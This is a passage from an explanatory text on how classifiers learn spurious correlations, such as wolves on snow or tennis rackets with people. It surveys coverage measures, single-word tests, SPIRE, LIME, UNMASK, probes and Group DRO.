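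An embedding can hide a gap if it represents one property much more strongly than another. Suppose the first coordinate represents shape and the second represents background, with wolves on snow at (1, 1) and huskies on grass at (−1, −1). A wolf on grass, at (1, −1), is a distance of 2 from both groups, so a radius of 1.5 leaves it uncovered. If the embedding represented background only a tenth as strongly, the wolves on snow would be at (1, 0.1) and the wolf on grass at (1, −0.1). They would be 0.2 apart, so the wolf on grass would count as covered. If the embedding instead represented shape only weakly, the wolf on grass would count as covered because it would be close to the huskies on grass.

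### Testing single words

In a text dataset, the words provide a ready-made list of features to check. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) test whether any single word predicts a label more often than it should. They argue that in tasks requiring an understanding of language, no word by itself should carry information about the label. "Amazing" often appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in sarcastic or negative ones.

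Let n be the number of times a word occurs, p the share of those occurrences with a particular label, and p0 the share expected if the word carries no information. The test statistic is

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n).

Suppose a word occurs in 400 examples, half of them in one of three equally common classes. Then p is 1/2, p0 is 1/3 and z is about 7.1. With only 12 examples and the same proportions, z would be about 1.2, which could easily be due to chance. Testing thousands of words will produce some high scores by chance, so the threshold has to be strict. For a vocabulary of 28,000 words, Gardner and colleagues' threshold corresponds to a z of about 5.

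They applied the test to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, and found many words above the threshold. "Nobody", "cat" and "sleeping" were associated with contradiction, and "outdoors" and "person" with the first sentence implying the second. They then gave single words to a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, the 50 words with the highest scores raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 words with the lowest scores. This suggests the model had learned the associations, although a single word is an unnatural input and the model may treat words differently within sentences.

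#### The effect of biased collection

Gardner and colleagues also argue that larger datasets will contain more of these correlations if people collect them with even a slight bias. In their model, a word is equally common in positive and negative examples, but the collector rejects a negative example containing the word with probability r. For every positive example with the word that enters the dataset, an average of 1 − r negative ones do. The share of positive examples among those with the word is therefore

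1 / (1 + 1 − r) = 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6 per cent. Collecting more data in the same way does not change this share, but the z score grows with the square root of n and reaches 5 at about 9,000 occurrences. More annotators can cancel out individual habits, but not biases they have in common, such as those caused by working from the same instructions.

In a large dataset, a word can get a high score from a very small bias, so the score does not show how much harm the word will do. In a 2022 reply, Jacob Eisenstein questioned whether correlations between words and labels are the right thing to look for. A word can correlate with a label even if changing the word would never change the label. Conversely, "not" might be equally common in positive and negative reviews, yet removing it from "not good" reverses the meaning. He concluded that almost every word will correlate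 with labels to some extent, and that people need knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations are a threat.

Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky raised a different objection the same year, arguing that balancing every individual word still leaves correlations between labels and combinations of words, which more capable models can exploit. Removing all such correlations could also remove useful information about the world. These objections weaken the claim that every single-word correlation is spurious, but the test is still an easy way to list correlations for people to examine.

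The test is harder to apply to images. In the original wolf and husky table, snow has a z score of about 22 for "wolf", but so does a wolf's shape. The test does not distinguish the spurious feature from the core one, because its assumption that no single feature should predict the label is false for this task.

### Contrast sets and checklists

People can also write tests for gaps they already suspect. In 2020, Gardner and a larger group introduced contrast sets, which experts make by slightly changing existing test examples, usually so that the correct label changes. The edited examples are near misses, like Winston's arch with touching uprights. The group made contrast sets for ten language datasets, and models scored up to 25 per cent lower on them than on the original tests.

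Editing examples does not always remove correlations between single words and labels. *Competency Problems* (Gardner et al.) shows that a word's correlation with the label disappears from the edited examples if s = (1 + e)/2, where s is the probability that an edit changes the label and e is the probability that it adds or removes the word. Most edits leave any particular word alone, so e is close to 0 and about half the edits should change the label.

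They compared this prediction with two existing contrast sets. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the ratio averaged 1.94, and almost no words in the edited questions correlated with the answer more than expected by chance. For IMDb film reviews, the ratio was close to 1, and the edited reviews had about as many words correlated with the label as the originals. A ratio close to 1 implies that nearly every edit changed the label, so a word that appeared mostly in positive reviews before editing would appear mostly in negative ones afterward. Combining the originals and the edits in one dataset would tend to cancel out the two correlations.

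Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList in 2020. It organises hand-written tests in a table, with a row for each ability, such as handling negation, and a column for each type of test. Some tests use simple cases with known answers, some make a change that should not affect the output, and some make a change that should shift the output in a known direction. For the wolf classifier, one test might replace snow with grass and check that the output stays the same. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as people who did not. The table helps users consider abilities they might have overlooked, but they still have to think of each one.

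### Whether coverage predicts performance

Cody and colleagues tested whether coverage is related to accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. Each image had four attributes: the digit, whether that digit normally contains a closed loop, the amount of ink, and the image's region in the autoencoder's embedding. They compared the pairs of attribute values in the upright and rotated images, and counted a rotated image as covered if all its pairs appeared in the upright data.

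| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from upright images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

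As accuracy fell, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily. But the share of rotated pairs missing from the upright images, which measures gaps in the training data, stayed between 5 and 10 per cent. Cody and colleagues also found no correlation between coverage and error in early experiments without the embedding region. The result therefore depended on both the direction of the comparison and the choice of attributes.

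Comparing individual images gives stronger evidence, because the network did worse on uncovered images at every angle. But coverage was far from enough for good performance, since the network misclassified 79 per cent of the covered images at 90 degrees.

Training the network further on only the uncovered images did not improve its average accuracy, and mixing them into a random sample gave worse results than using the random sample alone. Adding images from the regions that contained uncovered ones helped. The researchers suggest that the uncovered images were isolated, unusual cases, and that the network also needed more ordinary images from the same regions.

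Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, extended this work to six small datasets, including measurements of wine, rice and tumours. They calculated the share of training combinations absent from the correctly classified test examples, and the share absent from the misclassified ones. The two shares differed in nearly every case, by amounts that depended heavily on the dataset. However, a smaller set of examples usually contains fewer combinations. A classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time gives nine correct answers for every error, so the shares would differ even if its errors were random. The differences also grew with accuracy, as expected if set size explained part of them.

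Asudeh and colleagues tested the effect of a gap more directly, using records of 6,889 people from an investigation into software that predicts reoffending. They varied the number of Hispanic women in a classifier's training data from 0 to 80 and tested it on 20 others. With none in the training data, its accuracy for this group was below 50 per cent. Accuracy for the group improved as they added more, with smaller gains after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76 per cent. Each of the 20 women in the test changes the result by five percentage points, so it is uncertain exactly how accuracy improved as more were added.

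All these measures except the last count a combination as present if it appears once. One occurrence is enough to reveal many software faults, but a single training example may have almost no effect on a classifier. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study from Virginia Tech and NIST, therefore measured how often combinations appeared. It tested several older learning methods on one dataset and found that uneven frequencies could raise or lower performance, and that adding data did not always remove the effect. Standard measures of which features mattered most to a model did not predict the effect.

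*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) controlled coverage directly, though in image generators rather than classifiers. It trained models to draw coloured shapes, using about 15,000 images each time but varying the number of shape and colour combinations. In one setting, the models drew 38.4 per cent of new combinations correctly when training included a quarter of all combinations, and 100 per cent when it included three-quarters. More data cannot explain the improvement, because the number of images stayed roughly constant. Results levelled off once each shape had appeared in about six colours.

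Covering pairs may be enough for some tasks. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) describes robots trained on sequences of instructions. Robots trained on small sets that included every instruction but not every pair did poorly on new sequences. Those trained on 16 of the 64 possible sequences, chosen to preserve the relevant pairs, had a success rate of 78.2 per cent on new sequences, close to the overall rate of 78.6 per cent after training on all 64.

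The same level of coverage can lead to very different results. On Super-CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) found that models handled new combinations as well as familiar ones after training on only 20 per cent of the possible objects. The paper suggests that many of the objects' attributes did not matter for the questions the models had to answer. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that some pairs of attributes were consistently harder than others for most of the models it tested.

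These experiments show that missing combinations often cause errors, but there is no general coverage score above which a dataset is safe, so the list of missing combinations is more useful than the score.

### Attributes that nobody has named

The main objection to these methods is that most check only attributes that somebody thought to record. If the collector records the animal and the time of day but not the background, all four combinations of those two attributes are present, so coverage is 100 per cent. The project that photographed insects in alcohol had the same problem, because nobody would have listed bubble patterns as an attribute before learning that the classifier relied on them.

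One partial solution is to record how each example was collected, such as the date, place, camera and annotator. The students photographed one class of insects at a time, so a table of classes and dates would probably have had many empty cells, even though it did not record bubbles. Similarly, the hospital's name could stand in for the metal tokens on chest X-rays. These records do not help if the spurious feature is unrelated to anything in them, as when wolves happen to prefer snow.

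Embeddings and the single-word test do not require anyone to name attributes in advance. But an embedding includes only what its network has learned to represent, and the single-word test examines only individual words. Inspecting a classifier can reveal spurious features that nobody suspected, but only after training.

Naming more attributes multiplies the number of combinations to check. Twenty two-valued attributes have more than a million combinations. *TestifAI* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a covering array, which is a small set of tests that contains every combination of values for any t attributes. For t = 2, the same 20 attributes have only 760 pairs of values, and each example contains 190 of them.

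The result depends on how people divide a situation into attributes, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for systems that answer questions about images. Suppose testers have 12 ways to alter an image and 12 ways to alter a question. If they treat the image alteration as one attribute and the question alteration as another, covering every pair takes 144 tests. If they instead split each alteration into two attributes, with four possible types and three possible strengths, 16 tests can cover every pair of values. But those 16 tests leave out most of the original 144 combinations, so they provide a weaker guarantee.

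Checking that every pair of attribute values appears can also miss a spurious rule that depends on two attributes together. In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons, each shape appeared only in its own pair of diagonally opposite corners. Both shapes therefore appeared at the top, bottom, left and right, and all four corners were in use. All 12 pairs of values were present, so 2-way coverage was 100 per cent. Neither "top" nor "right" predicted the label alone, so the single-feature test gives both a score of 0, yet the network learned to rely on position. Only 3-way coverage reveals the gap, because the pictures contained four of the eight combinations of shape, height and side.

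A check of all 3-way combinations would miss a rule based on three attributes in the same way. Software testers can test only small combinations of settings because studies of real programs found that few faults involve many settings. We have no comparable evidence for the rules neural networks learn, and the stars and moons example shows that even a small network can learn a rule that a check of every pair would miss.

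## Detecting a spurious rule in a trained classifier

Checking the training data can show that snow predicts "wolf", meaning that the label is more common among photographs with snow than among those without it. It can't show whether a trained classifier uses the snow, which is the case if adding or removing snow, with everything else unchanged, changes the output. A classifier can ignore a correlation in its training data or rely on snow without one, so the data and the classifier need to be tested separately.

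Testing whether a classifier relies on a spurious feature is much easier when somebody already suspects a particular one. They can then compare the classifier's outputs on inputs with and without that feature, or edit it out of an input and see whether the output changes. When nobody suspects a feature, the test must also help find candidate features.

### Accuracy by group

The simplest test is to mark which test examples have the suspected feature and measure accuracy separately for each combination of label and feature, as researchers do with birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) applies this test to a classifier that detects tennis rackets, using COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on each of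 the four groups.

| | Person in the photograph | No person |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | 86.6% | 41.2% |
| No tennis racket | 99.5% | 100% |

The classifier found a racket about twice as often when a person was present. This difference has little effect on average accuracy because 99 per cent of COCO's racket photographs also show a person. The difference in the bottom row is only half a point, but false alarms on photographs of people account for roughly 40 per cent of the classifier's errors, because more than half of all the photographs show a person and only about 3 per cent show a racket.

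This test needs counterexamples, and when the training data lack them, the test data usually do too. Plumb and colleagues searched Google Images for more photographs so that every group had at least 30. With 30 photographs, an accuracy of 41 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the test can detect a difference of 45 points but not one of 10. In a dataset of skin lesions where coloured stickers predicted the diagnosis, too few malignant lesions had stickers to measure accuracy reliably, so the researchers had to use edited images.

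Even a large difference between groups doesn't prove that the classifier relies on people. A racket without a player may be harder to recognise because it is in a bag or half hidden under a chair.

### Hiding the suspected object

To separate these explanations, Plumb and colleagues edited photographs that contained both a racket and a person. Their method, SPIRE, covers the people with grey rectangles, leaves the racket visible, and counts how often the classifier's output changes. The output changed 63 per cent of the time. Each edited photograph still shows a racket, so it is a counterexample to the rule that a racket requires a person.

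Editing a photograph may affect the network in ways other than hiding the player, because ordinary photographs do not contain grey rectangles and the rectangles may also cover part of the tennis court. Measuring accuracy by group avoids these problems because it uses unedited photographs. For the racket, both tests suggest that the network relies on people, which makes the conclusion much more secure than either result alone.

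SPIRE repeats the edit for many pairs of objects. In COCO, about 2,700 pairs appear together in at least 25 training photographs. For 29 of these pairs, hiding one object changed the classifier's output for the other at least 40 per cent of the time. The table lists six of the 29, with how often the hidden object appears in all photographs and in photographs of the object to be detected.

| Object to detect | Hidden object | Frequency in all photographs | Frequency alongside the object to detect |
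|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | Person | 54% | 99% |
| Fork | Dining table | 10% | 76% |
| Frisbee | Dog | 4% | 24% |
| Toothbrush | Person | 54% | 54% |
| Bird | Sheep | 1% | 1% |
| Tie | Cat | 4% | 1% |

A check of the data would find the first three pairs. The classifier's output for toothbrushes also depended on people, but the check would miss this because people are no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in photographs generally. The tie and the cat are negatively correlated, and Plumb and colleagues report that earlier methods had not found such pairs.

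A classifier can also avoid learning a spurious rule even when two objects are strongly correlated in its training data. In a controlled experiment, the researchers chose 13 pairs of objects and built training sets of 2,000 photographs, varying how strongly the two objects in a pair were correlated. For five of the pairs, the classifier lost little or no accuracy on balanced test data even when the correlation was nearly complete. The researchers conclude that a correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a classifier to learn a spurious rule.

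SPIRE measures how much a classifier relies on a feature, but a person must decide whether that feature is spurious. When a classifier had to distinguish runways from streets, hiding the airplanes changed its output for about half of the runway photographs. Airplanes are a spurious feature if the target concept is the strip of tarmac, but a core feature if the target concept is an airport in use.

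The method also needs outlines of every object it hides. If these are missing, engineers can use another program to find the objects, as the researchers did for the stickers on skin lesions, but this introduces some errors. The method is less suited to negative correlations, because few photographs contain both objects. It also tests only objects that annotators have outlined, so it would not have found the bubbles around the insects or a difference in lighting.

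### Explanation maps

Researchers can use explanation maps, such as the saliency map that revealed the insect classifier's reliance on bubbles, without naming a feature in advance. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method that divides an image into patches, hides different combinations of them, and records how the output changes. It then fits a linear formula to these results, with one weight for each patch, and displays the patches with the largest weights. For text, it does the same with words. The formula describes the classifier only near that one input, since a formula this simple could not describe a whole neural network.

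In their best-known test, the researchers deliberately trained a flawed wolf and husky classifier, though later accounts presented the flaw as an accident. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf was on snow and no husky was. They then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of a pretrained network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

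The researchers showed ten of the classifier's outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier had labeled a wolf off the snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs.

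| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. The same students answered twice, and no group answered twice without explanations, so a second look at the two errors may have helped some of them. Nobody judged a sound classifier, so the study did not test whether the explanations would also make people distrust a good one. Snow is also an easy case because it is visible, has a familiar name and covers a separate part of the picture.

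In another experiment, which did include a better classifier, they trained two classifiers to tell online discussions of Christianity from discussions of atheism. The first used all the words, including message headers and authors' names, and the second used a dataset from which the researchers had removed many such clues. The first was right 94.0 per cent of the time on held-out messages and the second 88.6 per cent. On newly collected websites about the two subjects, the first scored 57.3 per cent and the second 69.0 per cent.

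Someone relying on held-out accuracy would therefore have chosen the worse classifier. People recruited online, without expertise in machine learning, were good at picking the better one after comparing explanations for a few documents. This shows that the explanations help when people can compare two classifiers and the misleading words make no sense as evidence, but an engineer with only one classifier has a harder task.

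A saliency map can also fail to reveal that a classifier relies on a spurious feature. Plumb and colleagues show a map for one racket photograph that might lead a viewer to conclude that the classifier was not using the person. But the classifier stopped detecting the racket when they removed the person, and still detected one when they removed only the racket. This kind of map measures the effect of tiny changes to individual pixels, which may differ greatly from the effect of removing a whole object.

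People must also look through many maps to find a pattern. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of this work by clustering similar maps, so that a person could examine a few groups. For an older image classifier, one cluster of horse photographs had maps concentrated on the corner that contained a copyright tag. Clustering can draw attention to an unsuspected feature, but someone still has to recognise it and test it by editing images.

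### Explanations and unknown features

The students in the wolf and husky experiment could see the snow and had seen two errors that pointed to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the harder case in which the user does not know what the spurious feature might be. They added chosen features to image datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on those features. They then tested three kinds of explanation: maps of influential pixels, scores for the influence of named concepts, and rankings of the training examples that most affected an output.

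All three kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user did not know what the spurious feature was, especially when the feature was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A map shows where a classifier gets its evidence but not which property of that area it uses. If the map highlights the background, the user still has to work out whether the classifier is using the blur, the colour or the objects in it.

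The maps of influential pixels could also wrongly suggest that a model relied on a spurious feature. An engineer who treated such a map as proof might spend weeks collecting counterexamples to a rule the classifier had never learned, and leave the rule it did learn uncorrected.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, proposing in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for unknown features. It sets out a way to score any kind of explanation, so researchers can compare maps with other methods on the same scale. Such tests compare explanations of a model that has learned a spurious rule with explanations of one that has not. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain some information about the rule. But an engineer checking a single model has no clean version to compare it with, and a measurable difference between two sets of maps may mean nothing to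 the person looking at them.

The safest use of an explanation is therefore to suggest a feature, which an edit or a comparison of groups can then test.

### Searching for groups of errors

A classifier's mistakes can also suggest that it learned a spurious rule, since such a rule should fail repeatedly on similar inputs. But people may not see the pattern unaided. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems.

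*Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (Chan, Amini and El-Assady, 2023) presents a tool that arranges a model's mistakes for inspection. The task is natural language inference (NLI), here deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The tool records the probability that the model gave to each training example's correct label at six points during training. It selects examples for which this probability stayed low or fluctuated and whose most similar examples, judged by the model's hidden states, have a different label. Many hard examples are mislabelled, so the tool keeps only those for which at least 75 per cent of the annotators agreed on the label.

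The selected examples are likely counterexamples already in the dataset. In one, the first sentence describes a crowd of people walking, most with backpacks, and the second describes people moving towards something that requires a backpack. The first does not imply the second, but the model predicted that it did. The dataset also has many examples in which the second sentence rephrases the first and is therefore implied by it. If such examples dominate, a model might learn that sentences with closely related meanings imply each other.

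Chan and colleagues found these patterns by using the tool themselves. They also used it to write a small set of new examples, and a model trained to be more robust got only about 30 per cent of them right. They wrote the examples to be difficult, so the score doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. They also didn't edit the suspected features one at a time, so the proposed explanations are plausible but unproven.

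Other methods group the errors automatically. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes one that clusters a model's internal representations, but each group has only a number, so a person must work out what its members share. Another method (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) uses language models to describe groups of errors in ordinary language. These descriptions are easier to understand, but a program can't apply them directly to new text to count how often the pattern occurs.

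Searches that group a classifier's errors fail when the correlation is complete. A classifier that has learned to identify wolves by snow makes no errors on the original wolf and husky photographs, so there are no errors to group. Rare counterexamples are also hard to find. If one photograph in a thousand is a counterexample, a test set of 10,000 has only about ten. If the classifier is wrong on 5 per cent of ordinary photographs, those ten errors are mixed with about 500 others.

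### Inspecting internal features

Inspecting a network's internal features can reveal a spurious rule even when no errors have been found. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's hidden states into many simpler features, and examined the text that activated each feature. They identified the features related to gender and removed their effect, after which the classifier relied more on profession.

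This test worked even though gender and profession were completely correlated in the training data, because the language model underneath the classifier already represented them separately. It would be less useful if a single internal feature combined the two. Some methods also find a relevant direction in the hidden states without identifying what it represents, so an engineer can measure the direction's effect but cannot easily judge whether it is spurious.

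### UNMASK

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, combines a search for unknown features in text with a causal test. It first tests for a correlation in the data, then tests whether the model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the sentence pairs in MNLI and then applied the method to them.

#### Finding candidates

The researchers first gave GPT-4o 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without the labels, and asked for up to five superficial patterns per batch. GPT-4o returned each pattern as a description and a short piece of code that outputs "true" or "false" for any pair of sentences. For example, the code might check whether the two sentences share more than two words. A different model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the description, and GPT-4o rewrote the code if it didn't.

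This produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. The program then ran each remaining piece of code on all the examples and tested whether the pattern was associated with a label. It measured the association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For example, if contradictions make up one-third of the examples without the pattern and two-thirds of those with it, the odds are 1/2 and 2, so the odds ratio is 4.

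To pass, a pattern had to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, remain statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests, and produce the same result on a separate 30 per cent of the examples. The program grouped overlapping patterns and kept the ten that scored best on a combination of association, frequency and precision. At this stage, Ravuru and Srivastava had shown only that the data contained ten correlations.

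#### Testing reliance

The next step was to look at examples that had the pattern but not the associated label. For a pattern associated with contradiction, these are pairs that have the pattern but are not contradictions. If the model relies on the pattern, it should classify such pairs as contradictions more often than it does when the pattern is absent. All ten patterns passed this test for both models.

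This is still a comparison of groups, so other differences between the examples might explain the result. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the relationship between the two sentences. Code confirmed that the pattern was gone. Qwen3-32B then judged the relationship without being told the intended answer, and GPT-4o tried again if the edit failed. For each accepted edit, they calculated

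Δp = p(associated label | edited text) − p(associated label | original text).

A pattern counted as used if the model's probability for the associated label fell by more than three percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. The table lists six of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
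|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 points | Yes | No |
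| Opposite absolute words, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 10.1 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and the results were the same for all three random seeds. Both models learned from the same data, so checking the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

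The last row is weaker evidence and leaves open whether the models use the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava present it as a case in which a strong correlation did not lead to reliance, but the average fall of 7.4 points is as large as for some patterns that passed, and the test had only 27 distinct examples. They estimate that a test of this size had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect that large.

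A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits that Qwen3-32B had accepted, half from MNLI and half from a dataset of online comments. Of these, 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the intended pattern. However, the edits often removed several patterns at once, so the fall in probability is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern. Rewriting a sentence can also change its style or length.

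#### Results on other text

On film reviews, the method found ten strongly correlated patterns in each of two datasets, mainly words such as "excellent" and "terrible". It could test 13 of the 20, and BERT's output did not depend significantly on any of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the sentiment the classifier is meant to detect. An edited review must still be positive after losing the word "excellent", so other words can support the same output. The result shows only that BERT doesn't need a particular word of praise, and it may still use such words. Ravuru and Srivastava ran this test with a single model and seed.

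On the online comments, which annotators had labelled toxic or not, the method confirmed all ten of its patterns for both models. Several were mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation. Together they covered six of the eight identity groups that annotators had marked in the dataset, missing only "male" and "female", although the method had no access to those marks. A simpler search for the single words most associated with toxicity found only insults.

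Words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of the patterns tested. In one run, removing them reduced BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. This is strong evidence that BERT uses insults, but they are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. The test also gives a positive result for mentions of a religion, so people must decide which pattern is spurious.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on pairs of chatbot replies in which one reply was marked as better. Among the pairs about safety, apologetic words strongly predicted the better reply. Among the pairs about mathematics, the better reply was more likely to contain a phrase offering to solve the problem step by step. They found only correlations, since they did not test any model on these data, and a model trained on the pairs might not learn to favour apologies.

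#### What UNMASK can miss

The method finds only patterns that a short piece of code can detect, which excludes topic, tone and most differences in meaning. Its successes on MNLI were also easier to achieve than finding an unknown feature would be, because researchers had described the problems with word overlap and negation years earlier, and their papers were very likely in GPT-4o's training data. The identity groups in the comments were well known too.

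A spurious feature is also harder to detect when it is completely correlated with a label. One optional filter discards any pattern that appears in more than 90 per cent of a label's examples, because such a pattern is probably part of the label's definition. In the wolf and husky table, snow appears in every photograph of a wolf, so an equivalent filter for images would discard it. Even without the filter, there would be no photographs of huskies on snow for the first test of reliance. Editing could supply them, but only if snow were still a candidate at the editing stage.

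### Probes that learn the wrong concept

Many tests of a model's internal features use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states to detect a concept. If a probe for "snow" works well on a wolf classifier's hidden states, engineers can measure how that concept affects the classifier's output. But the probe also learns from examples, so it can learn a spurious rule too.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes* with 148 concepts, such as "horse", "car" and "building". For each concept, they trained a linear probe on hidden states from a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 images that contained the concept and 50 that did not. They then built a second probe for each concept without any examples of that concept.

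For "horse", they ran the first probe on images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as having one. They then trained the second probe to separate these false alarms from ordinary images without horses, so it could learn only what the false alarms had in common, perhaps fields, fences or other animals. They tested both probes on new images with and without horses, and did the same for the other concepts. On average, the first type of probe was right 81 per cent of the time and the second, trained without any examples of the concept, 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

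High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a probe has learned its intended concept. The two probes for each concept also pointed in similar directions in the space of hidden states, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Probes for two related concepts, "sink" and "toilet", had a similarity of only 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues think this overlap shows that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious features. Some overlap is expected because the first probe selected the images used to train the second. The false alarms may also contain real features of the concept, such as four legs and a mane-like outline. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence, although they come from one network and small training sets. The researchers recommend also checking whether a probe responds to the part of the image that contains the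 object. Probes designed to use this spatial information matched their concepts better.

Concept bottleneck models, whose named concepts serve to explain their decisions, have a similar weakness. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a study in which the concept detectors responded to irrelevant background. In another study, researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and the model still gave a value for it. An engineer using these concepts to look for a spurious rule might read "wolf-shaped muzzle" in the explanation of a picture with no visible muzzle.

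In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a truth probe, a classifier that uses a language model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested probes of this kind on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", and found that they did not generalise reliably. If a probe is trained only on affirmative statements, its training data lacks counterexamples such as true statements that contain "not".

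The two-weight wolf classifier shows how this can happen. In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found that hidden states contained one direction for truth in general and another whose relation to truth reversed when a statement was negated. Let the first feature be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let the second be +a for a true affirmative statement and −a for a false one, with the signs reversed for negated statements. The two features are completely correlated in affirmative statements, so training a probe only on those statements gives the features weights in the ratio 1 to a. A true negated statement then gets a score proportional to 1 − a², just as a wolf on grass did. If a is greater than 1, the probe classifies the statement as false.

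In this calculation, adding an equal number of negated statements removes the problem. At the first step of training, affirmative statements adjust the weights along (1, a) and negated ones along (1, −a). The second components cancel, leaving only the weight for general truth. Bürger and colleagues found that probes trained on both kinds of statement generalised to both. Such a probe could still fail on other kinds of statement missing from its training data, so its users need to test it on those too.

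## Supplying counterexamples, or learning without them

If the training data contain a few counterexamples, such as huskies on snow, engineers can correct a classifier that relies on snow by giving those photographs more influence. If there are none, they can create some, or use unlabelled photographs to find out which rules are consistent with the labels.

### When the data contain a few counterexamples

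Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group of counterexamples has little effect. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead minimises the error on the group where it is highest. Annotators first record each training example's group, such as "husky on snow". During training, the program tracks each group's error and gives more weight to the groups with the highest errors.

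Suppose 5 per cent of the photographs are counterexamples, either huskies on snow or wolves on grass. The snow rule misclassifies all of them and nothing else, so its average error is 5 per cent and its worst-group error is 100 per cent. For a shape rule that misclassifies 10 per cent of each group, both errors are 10 per cent. Ordinary training minimises average error and so favours the snow rule, whereas Group DRO favours the shape rule because it minimises worst-group error.

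This advantage disappears if the network memorises the counterexamples, because every group then has zero error, leaving no worst group to improve. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found that Group DRO needed strong limits on memorisation, such as a heavier penalty on large weights or stopping training earlier. With these limits, it improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on their three tasks.

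Engineers can also remove familiar examples until the groups are equal in size. Adding ten huskies on snow and ten wolves on grass to the wolf and husky table would bring it to 1,020 photographs, but balancing the four groups would leave only 40. Still, Idrissi and colleagues reported in 2022 that simple balancing performs competitively with more complicated methods. In 2025 Mulchandani and Kim proposed a form of pruning that discards fewer examples. They found that networks learned a spurious feature mainly from a few of the examples that contained it. Removing those few could be enough to prevent this, and finding them did not require group labels.

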